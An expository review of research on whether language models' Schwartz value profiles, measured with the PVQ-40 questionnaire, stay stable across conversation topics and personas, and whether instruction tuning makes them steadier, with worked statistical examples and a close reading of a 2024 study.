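# How stable a language model's value profile stays across contexts, and how instruction tuning changes it

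## What a value profile is, and how base models differ from tuned ones

A language model generates text by predicting what comes next, piece by piece. Researchers can give a model a psychologist's values questionnaire. The model's value profile is the set of scores or ranks its answers give to values such as security, power and pleasure, relative to one another. Researchers use these profiles to compare models with each other and with people. These comparisons mean little if a profile depends heavily on what the model was doing just before it was given the questionnaire.

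Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) tested this on 21 models in *Stick to your Role!*. They opened one conversation with "1. e4", a common first move in chess, and another with "Tell me a joke." A second copy of the same model played the user, and after the two copies had exchanged three messages, the questionnaire came as the user's last message. For many of the models, the order of their values changed with the topic. One would expect a person to answer much the same way both times, since neither chess nor jokes bear on whether tradition matters more than pleasure.

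The context of an answer is everything the model has read before the question, including instructions, any role it has to play and the earlier conversation. How much does a model's value profile change when the context changes, and does the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant make the profile more stable?

### Schwartz's ten values and the questionnaire

Most of this research borrows its list of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In *Basic Human Values*, he treats values as desirable goals that hold across situations and differ in importance from person to person. He derives ten values from three requirements of human life: bodily needs, coordination with other people, and the survival and welfare of groups.

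| Value | What it aims at | Wider group |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by the standards of one's society | Self-enhancement |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Self-enhancement and openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement and novelty | Openness to change |
| Self-Direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
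| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Self-transcendence |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself | Self-transcendence |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms | Conservation |
| Security | Safety and stability for oneself and society | Conservation |

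The values form a circle, so Security at the bottom of the table is also next to Power at the top. Neighbouring values share a motive. For example, someone who seeks personal success usually strengthens their social position too, which serves both Achievement and Power. Values on opposite sides of the circle conflict. Pursuing success can obstruct helping others (Achievement against Benevolence), and seeking novelty undermines old customs (Stimulation against Tradition). Schwartz reports evidence for this structure in samples from 67 nations. People differ a great deal in which values they put first, but the pattern of compatible and opposed motives seems to be much the same everywhere.

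Because of these oppositions, a single value predicts behaviour poorly on its own. In one of Schwartz's studies, 90 participants divided money between themselves and an unnamed partner in a game. Among those who rated Benevolence above the median and Power below it, 87% chose the cooperative split, compared with 35% to 43% in the other three groups, including the group that rated both values high.

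The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-40) measures these priorities indirectly. Respondents read 40 short portraits of people and rate how similar each person is to themselves. One portrait for Power begins "It is important to him to be rich." There are six possible answers, which run from "very much like me" down to "not like me at all". Each value has between three portraits (Power, Hedonism and Stimulation) and six (Universalism), and its score is the average rating of its portraits.

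Schwartz built the questionnaire partly for children and for people whose schooling had not trained them in abstract thinking. It assumes that respondents can recognise their own values by comparing themselves with others, even if they cannot name them. Nobody knows whether that assumption holds for a language model. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) point out in *STONIC* that even with humans, researchers using the questionnaire infer priorities rather than observe them.

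The measurement is also fairly noisy in people. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) reports an average reliability of 0.64 for the ten PVQ-40 scores, where 1 would mean that the portraits for each value agree perfectly. Reliability for individual values ranges from 0.47 to 0.75. The portraits deliberately name no setting, such as work or family, because the theory treats values as general goals. Schwartz accepts that a person's priorities in a particular situation may vary around the general ones.

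### Why the scores are centred

Some respondents give higher ratings overall than others. Centring removes this difference by subtracting a respondent's mean over all 40 ratings from each of their ratings. Suppose one person averages 5 on the Security portraits, 3 on the Power portraits and 4 over the whole questionnaire, while another averages 4, 2 and 3. After centring, both score +1 for Security and −1 for Power.

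Centering the ratings makes sense if values are priorities. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, cite Schwartz's argument that trade-offs between values influence behaviour, so a questionnaire should measure their relative importance. But they do not think the discarded mean is always an artefact. Someone who rates nearly every value as important may simply be more guided by values in general, which could matter for some purposes, such as predicting well-being. The mean matters less for a profile, where only relative standing counts.

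Kovač and colleagues describe centring as crucial, but its effect depends on the comparison. Subtracting one number from all ten of a respondent's scores cannot change their order. If a researcher asks whether one model ranks its values the same way after two conversations, centring makes no difference to the answer. It does make a difference when the researcher lines up many respondents on a single value, because a generous rater would otherwise come out high on everything. (Their appendix gives the coding of the answers as 1 to 5, which cannot fit six options. Borg and Bardi use 1 to 6, so this is probably a slip.)

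### Base models and tuned models

Developers first train a language model only to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. The result, called a base model, can hold a great deal of knowledge without tending to answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes asking Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, to continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model correctly began with George W. Bush, but then went on to the governor of Florida, a deadline in a law on internet gambling and an international convention on plant varieties. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, shows a small base model treating an instruction as text to complete rather than following it.

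A values questionnaire is an odd test for a base model. Each item describes a person, and the respondent rates how much that person is "like you", but for a base model "you" is whichever speaker the preceding text suggests. The answers arguably don't describe any one respondent. One might therefore expect the model's profile to vary with the context, though it could also stay stable if the model gives much the same answers whoever the speaker is.

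An instruction-tuned model, or tuned model for short, is a base model that developers have trained further to follow instructions or hold a conversation. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example prompts paired with the desired answers. According to Lambert, the model mainly learns the format of an exchange and the basic ability to follow instructions at this stage.

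The next step is often preference optimisation, which uses judgments of which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several answers to the same prompt, and a separate reward model learns to predict their rankings. The developers then adjust the language model to produce answers the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly from the comparisons. Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. He also describes a newer method, reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

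Not every tuned model goes through all of this. Among the models that Kovač and colleagues tested, one version of Mistral had only supervised fine-tuning, the Llama 2 chat models also had RLHF, and the tuned version of Mixtral had supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. Because "tuned" covers different training methods, a finding about one method may not hold for another.

Tuned models also take their input in a chat template, which wraps each message in special markers that show who is speaking. The model learns these markers during tuning, so a base model may not be able to use them. When *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) gave chat-formatted prompts to Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small base model, the output was gibberish, and the experiment had to use plain text instead. Kovač and colleagues handled the problem by giving base models a line announcing a conversation, followed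 by messages with the speaker's name in front of each. They gave the tuned models the same content in each model's own template.

Giving each model its own format is sensible, but it complicates the comparison, because a difference between the models could then come from the training or from the format. The ideal test uses a matched pair, a base model and the tuned model made from it, and tests both in the same way.

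In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) separated the effects of tuning and the chat template on a related question, how models talk about themselves. He took eight pairs of base and tuned models and ran the tuned ones with and without their chat template. On prompts that invited the model to describe itself, base models gave disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI" in 12% of answers. Tuned models gave them in 36% of answers without the template and 53% with it. The template alone therefore accounted for about 17 points of the 41-point gap between base models and tuned models in normal use, with the template.

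The rate of talk about inner experience ("I feel") was 5.5% for base models, 15% for tuned models in plain text and 1% for tuned models with the template. Comparing only the base models with the templated ones would suggest that tuning suppresses such talk, but without the template the tuned models produced more of it than the base models. Maczan's models were small, with at most 9 billion parameters, and he did not measure values. Still, researchers who change the format along with the model when studying value profiles could likewise mistake an effect of the format for an effect of tuning.

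### What the answers can show

Discussions of AI values often conflate three questions: which values a model expresses, how consistently it expresses them, and whether it acts on them. A model that ranked Power first after every conversation would have a perfectly stable profile, but that profile would worry most people. A stable questionnaire profile also doesn't guarantee that a model will act accordingly. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave the PVQ-40 to ten tuned models and then asked them to resolve concrete conflicts between values. The models' priorities shifted between the two tasks, and even the second task collected only written answers about invented situations, not evidence of how the models act.

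The phrase "expressed values" describes a model's answers and leaves open whether the model has values in any deeper sense. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) go further. They define a model's values as a "latent and stable preference structure" behind its judgments, and conclude from tests of 106 models that such structures exist. Part of their evidence is that the models' profiles cluster tightly at the edge of the range found among about 95,000 human survey respondents.

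The clustering shows that models tend to answer alike, and differently from most people. Similar training could produce similar answers without any stable preference underneath, so it seems premature to infer an inner structure. But the definition does show why research on stability matters. If values must be stable, there are only weak grounds for saying that a model has values when its priorities change after a user asks it for a joke.

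Users sometimes want a model's value profile to change. Developers and researchers often instruct a model to play a persona, a particular character or person, and a model told to be Gandalf should not answer like one told to be Sauron. Kovač and colleagues count this change as wanted, and a shift caused by an unrelated topic of conversation as unwanted. Which changes are wanted depends on how the model is used. Someone simulating a varied population needs the values to follow the persona, while the developer of a public assistant may prefer that they stay the same even when a user asks for a villain, to protect against misuse.

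A model's value profile should not have to stay perfectly fixed, since passing cues affect people too. Schwartz notes that coming across words related to a value in a puzzle can bring that value to mind and make it more likely to affect behaviour. But that is a much smaller change than a reordering of the model's priorities after a casual conversation about chess.

The evidence conflicts on whether tuning reduces the unwanted kind of change. Kovač and colleagues found that every tuned model kept its order of values across conversation topics better than its base model did. In the same year, *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) reported that base models were generally more consistent than their tuned counterparts. The later and much larger *STONIC* study did not settle the question, because 18 of the 35 model set-ups it tested lacked usable data for its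 main comparison, and base models were especially likely to give answers that did not fit the required format.

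## How the stability of a profile is calculated, and what makes it vary

Psychologists have two ways of measuring whether people's values stay the same over several years. Kovač and colleagues adapted both to language models by comparing a model's values in two contexts instead of at two points in time.

Ipsative stability is the correlation between the order of a single respondent's values in one context and their order in another. Rank-order stability is calculated across a population, one value at a time. For example, the researcher ranks all the respondents by their score on Benevolence in each of two contexts, then correlates the two rankings. The population is usually one model playing many personas.

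### How the two measures can disagree

Suppose three characters score 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0 on Benevolence after a chat about grammar, and 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 after a chat about chess. All three stay near −1 on Power. Every character still ranks Benevolence above Power, so ipsative stability is perfect for these two values. But the characters' Benevolence scores were so close that changes of at most 0.2 reversed their order, which gives a rank-order correlation of −1.

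Now suppose the characters start at 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 on Benevolence and at −1.5, −1.0 and −0.5 on Power. The chess chat lowers each character's Benevolence by two points and raises their Power by two. The characters keep their order on both values, so rank-order stability is perfect, yet they all now rank Power above Benevolence.

Kovač and colleagues saw something like the first case when they lengthened the conversations of Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, a tuned model playing 60 characters from Tolkien's books. Average rank-order stability fell from 0.42 after three messages to 0.15 after 43, while ipsative stability hardly changed. To find out why, they estimated a neutral profile by giving the same model the questionnaire with no persona and no conversation. As the conversations grew longer, each character still had a steady order of values, but its profile moved towards the neutral one.

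A population can also consist of different models. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) measured the cultural orientation of 20 models with scenarios that offer two defensible choices. The models largely kept their order across roles, topics, languages and sampling settings, even though scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale. A model's score can therefore change even when rank-order stability is high.

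### A worked example with ten values

The usual correlation between two rankings is Spearman's:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of values and d is the difference between a value's two ranks. The result is 1 if the two orders are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. With ten values, the denominator is 990. The ranks below are invented.

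| Value | Context 1 | Context 2 | Context 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Universalism | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Self-Direction | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Security | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Hedonism | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Achievement | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Conformity | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Stimulation | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Tradition | 9 | 10 | 8 |
| Power | 10 | 9 | 9 |

Between contexts 1 and 2, eight values each move one place, so the squared differences add up to 8 and ρ = 1 − 48/990 = 0.95. Between contexts 1 and 3, Self-Direction falls seven places, which adds 49 to the sum, and the seven values below it each move up one, which adds 7. The total is 56, and ρ = 0.66. Between contexts 2 and 3, the total is 64 and ρ = 0.61. The ipsative stability of this profile is the mean of the three correlations, 0.74.

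One value falling from third to last, while the other nine keep their order, is enough to produce the 0.66. A moderate shuffle of the whole list could give the same figure, so the correlation alone doesn't show what kind of change took place. The average also doesn't show that nearly all of the instability comes from context 3. Kovač and colleagues used five conversation topics, which make ten pairs, and a single unusual topic would affect four of them.

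Chance also affects the correlation, because a profile has only ten values. Correlations between random orderings have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√9, or about 0.33. A single correlation of 0.3 is therefore weak evidence of stability, although an average over many runs is stronger evidence.

Spearman's correlation also ignores the size of the gaps between scores. A swap between two values 0.01 apart can lower the correlation as much as a swap between two values a full point apart. Ties are common because each PVQ-40 score averages only three to six ratings. Researchers give tied values the mean of the ranks they share and then correlate the ranks directly, because Spearman's shortcut formula assumes no ties. If a model gives every portrait the same rating, all the values tie and the correlation is undefined.

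Didenko and colleagues used Kendall's W instead of an average correlation. W measures the agreement among several rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, and it is higher than the average correlation for the same data. For m rankings, the average Spearman correlation is (mW − 1)/(m − 1), so the example above, with an average correlation of 0.74, has a W of 0.83. Other studies compare whole distributions of answers instead of rankings, for instance with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Figures from different studies are therefore often on different scales, even when they are all called consistency.

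### What noise does to a correlation

A correlation below 1 can occur even when context has no effect. Language models usually pick each word at random from a set of likely ones, so the same question can get different answers in the same context.

Suppose each value's score is a fixed part, the same in every context, plus noise that is independent each time. Two sets of scores then share only the fixed part. Their covariance across the ten values is the variance of the fixed part, and the variance of each set is the fixed variance plus the noise variance. The expected correlation is therefore about

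var(fixed) / (var(fixed) + var(noise))

With a fixed variance of 0.30 and a noise variance of 0.10, the correlation is 0.75. With the same fixed variance and a noise variance of 0.70, it is 0.30. Most readers would call the first model stable and the second unstable, but context has no systematic effect on either. (The formula describes scores; the correlation between ranks is usually close to it.)

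If the fixed part of a profile has a variance of 0.30, and context and noise each add 0.10, the correlation between contexts is 0.30/0.50, or 0.60. Two runs in the same context share both the fixed part and the context effect, so they correlate at 0.40/0.50, or 0.80. Dividing 0.60 by 0.80 gives 0.75, the correlation between contexts without any noise. A researcher who has only the 0.60 cannot tell how much of the gap between 0.60 and 1 comes from context rather than noise, so these studies need a baseline that repeats the same questions in the same context.

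Averaging complicates comparisons between studies. If a researcher averages each value's score over ten repeats before correlating, the noise variance falls from 0.70 to 0.07, and the noisy model's correlation rises from 0.30 to 0.81. If the researcher instead averages fifty correlations from single runs, the result stays near 0.30. Two studies could therefore report very different stability for the same model in the same contexts.

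Real models show the same contrast between single answers and averages. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), 50 models answered the same questionnaire items twice. Answers to three items with identical prompts matched exactly in 70.5% of cases and correlated at 0.55. For 35 items that recurred in different questionnaires, each model's average answer correlated at 0.915 between the two occasions.

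Repeating the same trials can also show how high a correlation a researcher could observe, given the noise in the measurements. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), which studied test questions rather than values, compared random halves of each model's trials. On one benchmark, the halves agreed closely enough that a true correlation of 0.30 between models would have appeared as at least 0.22, so noise alone couldn't explain the near-zero correlations the paper found.

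More repetition reduces only noise, however. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, asked models about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown and free time, using five prompt formats with five repeats of each. In the five models with complete data, differences between repeats made up 31.1% of the variance. Doubling the repeats would raise the estimated reliability of a model's profile only from 0.35 to 0.38, while doubling the formats would raise it to 0.52.

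Hung also simulated data in which the format had no effect. The method still attributed 28% of the model-specific signal to the format on average, compared with 88% in the real data. The baseline for the 88% is therefore 28% rather than zero, just as the baseline for a noisy questionnaire is a correlation below 1.

### A study that repeated the questions

As a baseline, Du, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, measured how consistently four tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answer when the same question is repeated. They used the PVQ-40 and INVP, a set of 1,613 invented situations. In each situation, the model says which of two values should come first and then chooses one of two actions. Each model answered every question ten times, and the flip rate is the share of questions on which its answer changed at least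 once.

They also had the models answer each question ten times in free text and checked whether the stance stayed the same. The last column below shows the Spearman correlation, calculated from the value rankings they published for the original and the paraphrased PVQ-40.

| Model | Flip rate, PVQ-40 | Flip rate, INVP values | Same stance in all ten free-text answers, PVQ-40 | Correlation of rankings, original and paraphrased PVQ-40 |
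|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 100% | 0% | 57.5% | 0.67 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 29.3% | 23% | 0.90 |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0.6% | 10% | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.5% | 34.1% | 38% | 0.87 |

Mistral-7B never changed a PVQ-40 rating, while GLM4-9B changed its rating at least once on every question. But the flip rate is a strict measure, because a single different answer counts as a flip. A model that gives its usual answer 95% of the time has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of giving at least one different answer in ten tries. A move from "like me" to "somewhat like me" also counts as much as a move from one end of the scale to the other.

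The PVQ-40 has six options and INVP has two, which seems to explain only part of the gap between the two tests. When Du and colleagues added four options to the INVP choices, GLM4-9B's flip rate on values rose from 0% to 56.7%, but Qwen2.5-7B's fell slightly, from 34.1% to 30.5%.

A model that always gave the same answer to a repeated question could still change its answer when the question was reworded. The researchers also paraphrased the questions, added spelling mistakes and altered the options. After minor changes of this kind, only about 21% of Mistral-7B's PVQ-40 answers matched its usual answer to the original question, but its ranking of the ten values barely changed. This can happen if, for example, most ratings go up or down together.

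In another test, a second copy of the same model argued against the first copy's answer for up to nine rounds. This is a much harsher test than a chat about chess, because the second copy challenges the answer directly. On the PVQ-40, every model except Llama-3-8B tended to change its answer after one round. In the INVP situations, Llama-3-8B was the least resistant, changing its choice in 91.9% of cases after one round, and Mistral-7B was the most resistant. For 42.5% of the PVQ-40 questions, Qwen2.5-7B's first answer broke the required format, so the argument never started.

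The free-text answers were about five sentences long and began with "In my view". The language model DeepSeek-R1 sorted them into agreement, disagreement, neutrality and no stance, and its labels had closely matched those of two other models on a sample. GLM4-9B went from the least consistent model on ratings to the most consistent in free text, and Mistral-7B did the opposite. The coarser categories may account for some of GLM4-9B's improvement, since a shift between "like me" and "very much like me" isn't counted as a change when both are classed as agreement.

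The models also often gave different answers in the two formats. A model's most common free-text stance matched its multiple-choice answer on only 10% to 30% of PVQ-40 questions and 57% to 69% of INVP questions. The models' stated confidence was a weak predictor of their consistency. On the PVQ-40, the correlation between the two ranged from −0.36 to 0.28.

In Du and colleagues' study, four tuned models of similar size covered the entire possible range of flip rates on the PVQ-40, so it isn't safe to assume that a base model and its tuned version are equally noisy. The study tested no base models, so it doesn't directly show whether tuning makes values more stable.

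### The sources of variation

Sampling is one of at least nine things that can make two profiles from the same model differ.

| Source | What differs between the two answers |
|---|---|
| Sampling | Only the random choice of words |
| Option order | Which answer comes first, or which letter it has |
| Wording | The phrasing of the instruction, portrait or options |
| Topic | The subject of the earlier conversation |
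| Conversation length | The number of messages before the question |
| Persona | The character named in the instruction |
| Language | The language of the prompt |
| Answer format | A rating, a choice between actions or free text |
| Scorer | The person or program that turns a text into a score |

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) distinguishes sources of variation that shrink with averaging, such as the choice of items, the wording and repeats, from fixed choices, such as the scoring method and the temperature (which controls how random the sampling is). If a study uses one scorer throughout, repeating it won't remove any bias that scorer has. Chetvergov and colleagues found that profiles differed by answer format, set of scenarios and scorer.

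Setting the temperature to zero, which should make the model always pick the most likely word, removes most of the sampling noise but not always all of it. Didenko and colleagues cite a test by the company Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different texts because of how the server grouped requests into batches. Kovač and colleagues avoided random answers by taking the most probable answer letter each time, but their models still generated the preceding conversations, which could differ from run to run.

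In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared plain repetition with several other sources of variation. They ran a 120-statement personality questionnaire, rather than a values questionnaire, three times per condition. The figures below are the share of statements on which GPT-3.5-Turbo, a tuned model from OpenAI, gave the same answer in all three runs.

| What changed between the runs | Each question asked alone | Earlier questions and answers kept |
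|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87% | 92% |
| Temperature | 41% | 72% |
| Wording of the options | 12% | 70% |
| Order of the options | 12% | 59% |

The first row shows that repetition accounts for a small part of the disagreement in the last two rows, and that the options account for far more.

Keeping the earlier answers in the conversation made the model more consistent, probably because it followed the pattern of those answers. But it also moved the personality scores away from the scores the model gave without any history, and Sandhan and colleagues describe this shift as extreme in the two GPT models they tested. A model can therefore be very consistent within one conversation and still have a different profile in the next. Kovač and colleagues presented each portrait separately after the same conversation, so that one answer could not influence another.

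Even when researchers deliberately reorder the answer options, they need a baseline for how often answers change when the same prompt is repeated. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), shuffling the options on a law school admission test changed 25% to 30% of small models' answers. The changes went from right to wrong about as often as from wrong to right, which suggests noise rather than a preference for a position.

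### How a letter bias can pass for stability

Some models prefer a particular answer position or letter. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models questions from a US census survey and found that they favoured whichever answer had the letter A. The bias was about as strong in tuned models as in base models.

A bias toward one answer letter can raise or lower measured stability, depending on whether the order of the options stays the same across contexts. Suppose a model always picks A, and each portrait has its own random order of options. If the researcher keeps those orders the same in every context, the model gives the same ratings each time and the correlation is 1, although its answers have nothing to do with values. If the researcher draws new orders for each context, the ratings are unrelated and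 the correlation is about 0.

A partial bias has the same effect to a lesser degree. Suppose the variance in the scores is 0.10 from the fixed part, 0.30 from the letter bias and 0.10 from noise. With fixed orders, the bias behaves like part of the profile, and the correlation is 0.40/0.50, or 0.80. With new orders, it behaves like noise, and the correlation is 0.10/0.50, or 0.20. Without the bias, the correlation would be 0.10/0.20, or 0.50, so fixed orders overstate the profile's stability and new orders understate it.

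Kovač and colleagues calculated ipsative stability separately for each of 50 orders of the answer options, then averaged the results. A model's bias toward certain answer letters could therefore count as stability in their figures. Averaging the scores over many orders within each context before correlating them would largely remove this effect.

Letter bias matters when comparing base and tuned models. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged over the possible orders of the answer options, base models' answers became almost evenly spread over the options, whatever the question, while tuned models' answers still varied noticeably between questions. If the same holds for values questionnaires, many base models have only a weak profile without the letter bias, and a low correlation may mean that there was little profile to preserve.

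Keeping the options in a fixed order doesn't guarantee a constant bias either. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 4 favoured earlier options in every test condition, but that the strength of this preference varied about fivefold. A bias that changes with the prompt would look like a change in values even if the option order stayed the same.

### Stability and human-like structure

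A model's value profile can be stable without resembling a person's. According to Schwartz's circle of values, people who rate Power highly tend to rate Achievement highly too and Universalism lower. This pattern appears across many respondents, so a single profile cannot show it, however often a model repeats that profile.

*Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2024) looked for this pattern in six tuned models, including GPT-4, Gemini Pro and two versions of Llama 3.1. It used a longer questionnaire of 57 portraits, which divides Schwartz's ten values into 19, and put all the portraits into one prompt. Each model answered 300 times with each of five kinds of prompt, at two temperatures. The comparison data came from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups.

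The basic prompt contained only the instructions. Three others told the model to answer as a person with a given name, with a given age, gender, job and hobby, or with a short biography written by a model. The fifth, called value anchoring, ended with "Answer as a person that is [value]", where [value] was a phrase such as "protecting the natural environment from destruction or pollution". These phrases came from a different questionnaire, so the model didn't see the wording of the portraits in advance.

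The average ranking of the values was often close to the human ranking, with correlations above 0.8 for many combinations of model and prompt. GPT-4 with the basic prompt was an exception, with a very low correlation.

To compare the relations between values, Rozen and colleagues calculated the correlation between each pair of values across the 300 runs. They then placed the values on a two-dimensional map so that strongly correlated values were close together. After rotating and aligning this map with the human one, they added up the squared distances between each value's two positions, so a perfect match would score 0.

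The distances ranged from 0.42 to 0.92 with the basic prompt and from 0.10 to 0.23 with value anchoring. Anchoring did not always have an advantage over other prompts, since GPT-4 did about as well with the generated biographies (0.25 and 0.22 at the two temperatures) as with anchoring (0.23 and 0.22).

A model told to care about one value also gave high scores to that value's neighbours on the circle and low scores to values on the opposite side. Averaged over all the anchors, the scores roughly followed a sine wave around the circle, though the fit was weaker for Gemma 2 9B than for the other models. Because anchoring affects the other values in this way, combining runs with different anchors produces the human pattern of correlations.

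The models can evidently reproduce how values relate to one another, at least when a prompt gives them an anchor. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) obtained a similar circle from the newer GPT-OSS-120B with prompts about values, and found that larger models were not consistently better at this. But the differences between respondents come from the anchors, which are spread around the whole circle. The result shows that models can play people with coherent values, but it provides little evidence about the values a model expresses when it isn't playing anyone.

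Human-like relations between values and a stable profile can each occur without the other. With the basic prompt, Rozen and colleagues often found almost no variation between runs. Such a model has high ipsative stability across repeated runs, but its answers vary too little to reveal any relations between its values. With anchoring, the relations looked human, while the profile changed from one anchor to the next, as the prompt intended. The experiment did not include earlier conversations, so it doesn't show whether a given anchored persona would keep its profile after a chat about chess. Internal-consistency coefficients don't show this either, because they measure whether the portraits for one value get similar ratings.

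## The 2024 questionnaire study that found every tuned model steadier than its base

Kovač and colleagues published *Stick to your Role!* in *PLOS ONE* in August 2024. They mainly wanted to know which families of models keep their values across conversation topics, and how well a model can play a population of characters. They did not design the study to test the effect of tuning, and they compare tuned models with base models in only a few paragraphs, but this comparison is still the clearest published evidence that tuning makes a model's values steadier.

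### Which models form matched pairs

The 21 models came from six families.

| Family | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 7B, 13B, 70B | A chat version of each |
| Mistral | Mistral-7B | Instruct-v0.1, Instruct-v0.2, Zephyr |
| Mixtral | Mixtral-8x7B, in full and 4-bit versions | Mixtral-Instruct, in full and 4-bit versions |
| Qwen | 7B, 14B, 72B | None |
| Phi | Phi-1, Phi-2 | None |
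| GPT-3.5 | None | Versions from late 2023 and January 2024 |

Zephyr is a version of Mistral-7B tuned with DPO. The 4-bit models are compressed copies that store each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16.

The table contains eight comparisons between a tuned model and its base: three in the Llama 2 family, three in Mistral and two in Mixtral. These comparisons are not all independent, because the three tuned Mistral models share one base and the two Mixtral comparisons use the same pair of models at different precisions. The study can't show how tuning affects Qwen, Phi or GPT-3.5, because it doesn't include both tuned and base models from any of those families.

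### From a short chat to a profile

The researchers wrote only the first message of each conversation. Besides the chess move and the request for a joke, these messages were an offer to write a poem in turns, a question about the Battle of Hastings and a sentence to check for grammar mistakes. The researchers told the second copy of the model, which played the user, to simulate a human using a chatbot and to keep each reply to one sentence.

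Each portrait came with six possible answers, labelled A to F in random order. The prompt ended with the word "Answer" and an opening bracket, which makes a capital letter the likely continuation. Kovač and colleagues took the most probable of the six letters as the model's answer.

This method gets an answer to every portrait from every model, including base models that might have produced unusable text if allowed to write freely. But it also records an answer when a model barely prefers one letter to another.

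In each run, a model responded to 40 portraits after each of five conversations, giving 200 answers. In the experiment without personas, each model went through 50 runs with different orders of the answer options, or 10,000 answers. Half of the runs used the version of the questionnaire for men and half the version for women. The researchers averaged Spearman's correlation over the ten pairs of topics within each run, then averaged the results over the 50 runs to get the model's ipsative stability.

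### The results without a persona

Kovač and colleagues give figures in their text for nine of the models.

| Model | Kind | Ipsative stability |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-Instruct | Tuned | 0.84 |
| Mixtral-Instruct, 4-bit | Tuned | 0.82 |
| Qwen-72B | Base | 0.73 |
| Zephyr | Tuned | 0.62 |
| Mistral-Instruct-v0.2 | Tuned | 0.48 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | Tuned | 0.47 |
| Phi-2 | Base | 0.30 |
| Qwen-7B | Base | 0.18 |
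| Llama 2 70B | Base | 0.17 |

In the 2024 questionnaire study, every tuned model was more stable than its base version. Llama 2 70B is the only base model whose tuned version is also in the table, and the tuned version scored 0.30 higher. The other pairs appear only as bars in a chart, but the text allows some rough limits. Only four models reached 0.59, the lower of two human figures used for comparison. The base version of Mixtral was not one of them, so its tuned version must have scored at least 0.25 higher. Mistral-7B was less stable than Mistral-Instruct-v0.2, so it scored below 0.48 and at least 0.14 lower than Zephyr.

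The researchers reported low stability in every Llama 2 model except 70B Chat, so in the two smaller Llama 2 pairs, the tuned model was steadier than its base but still unstable.

If tuning made no difference and each comparison were a coin toss, the tuned model would be steadier in all eight comparisons once in 256 tries. But the comparisons involve only five distinct base models, from two developers, and five out of five would happen once in 32 tries. The researchers also ran t-tests on all 210 possible pairs of models, correcting for the number of tests, but they don't report the results for the eight pairs separately in the text. These tests presumably treat the 50 runs as the sample. Since all the runs share the same five topics, even a significant difference might not carry over to other topics.

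In an earlier version of the paper, which covered 19 models, Kovač and colleagues reported 0.78 for Qwen-72B instead of the later 0.73, and 0.45 for Mistral-Instruct-v0.2 instead of 0.48. Changes of this size would not eliminate the gaps for Llama 2 70B or Mixtral, but they could reverse a very small gap.

Qwen-72B, a base model, was more stable than every tuned model outside the Mixtral family, which suggests that a stable profile doesn't require tuning. It scored 0.56 higher than Llama 2 70B, a base model of almost the same size. That difference is nearly twice the one between Llama 2 70B and its chat version, so model family mattered at least as much as tuning. The study included no tuned version of Qwen-72B, so it can't show whether tuning would have raised the score further.

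### What else differed within the pairs

The tuned models received the conversation in their own chat templates, while the base models received a plain transcript with speakers' names. Maczan's results on models' self-descriptions show that the template alone can change a tuned model's answers considerably. Kovač and colleagues did not also run the tuned models on the plain transcript, so their comparison can't separate the effect of tuning from that of the template.

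Kovač and colleagues did test whether the placement of the persona mattered. The Llama 2 chat models and Zephyr received their persona in the system message, a separate slot for standing instructions, whereas Mixtral-Instruct and the two Mistral-Instruct models received it in an ordinary user message. The researchers tried both placements on the Llama 2 chat models, and neither made them stable. The system message is therefore unlikely to have caused Llama 2's low scores with personas, but this test did not compare a template with a transcript.

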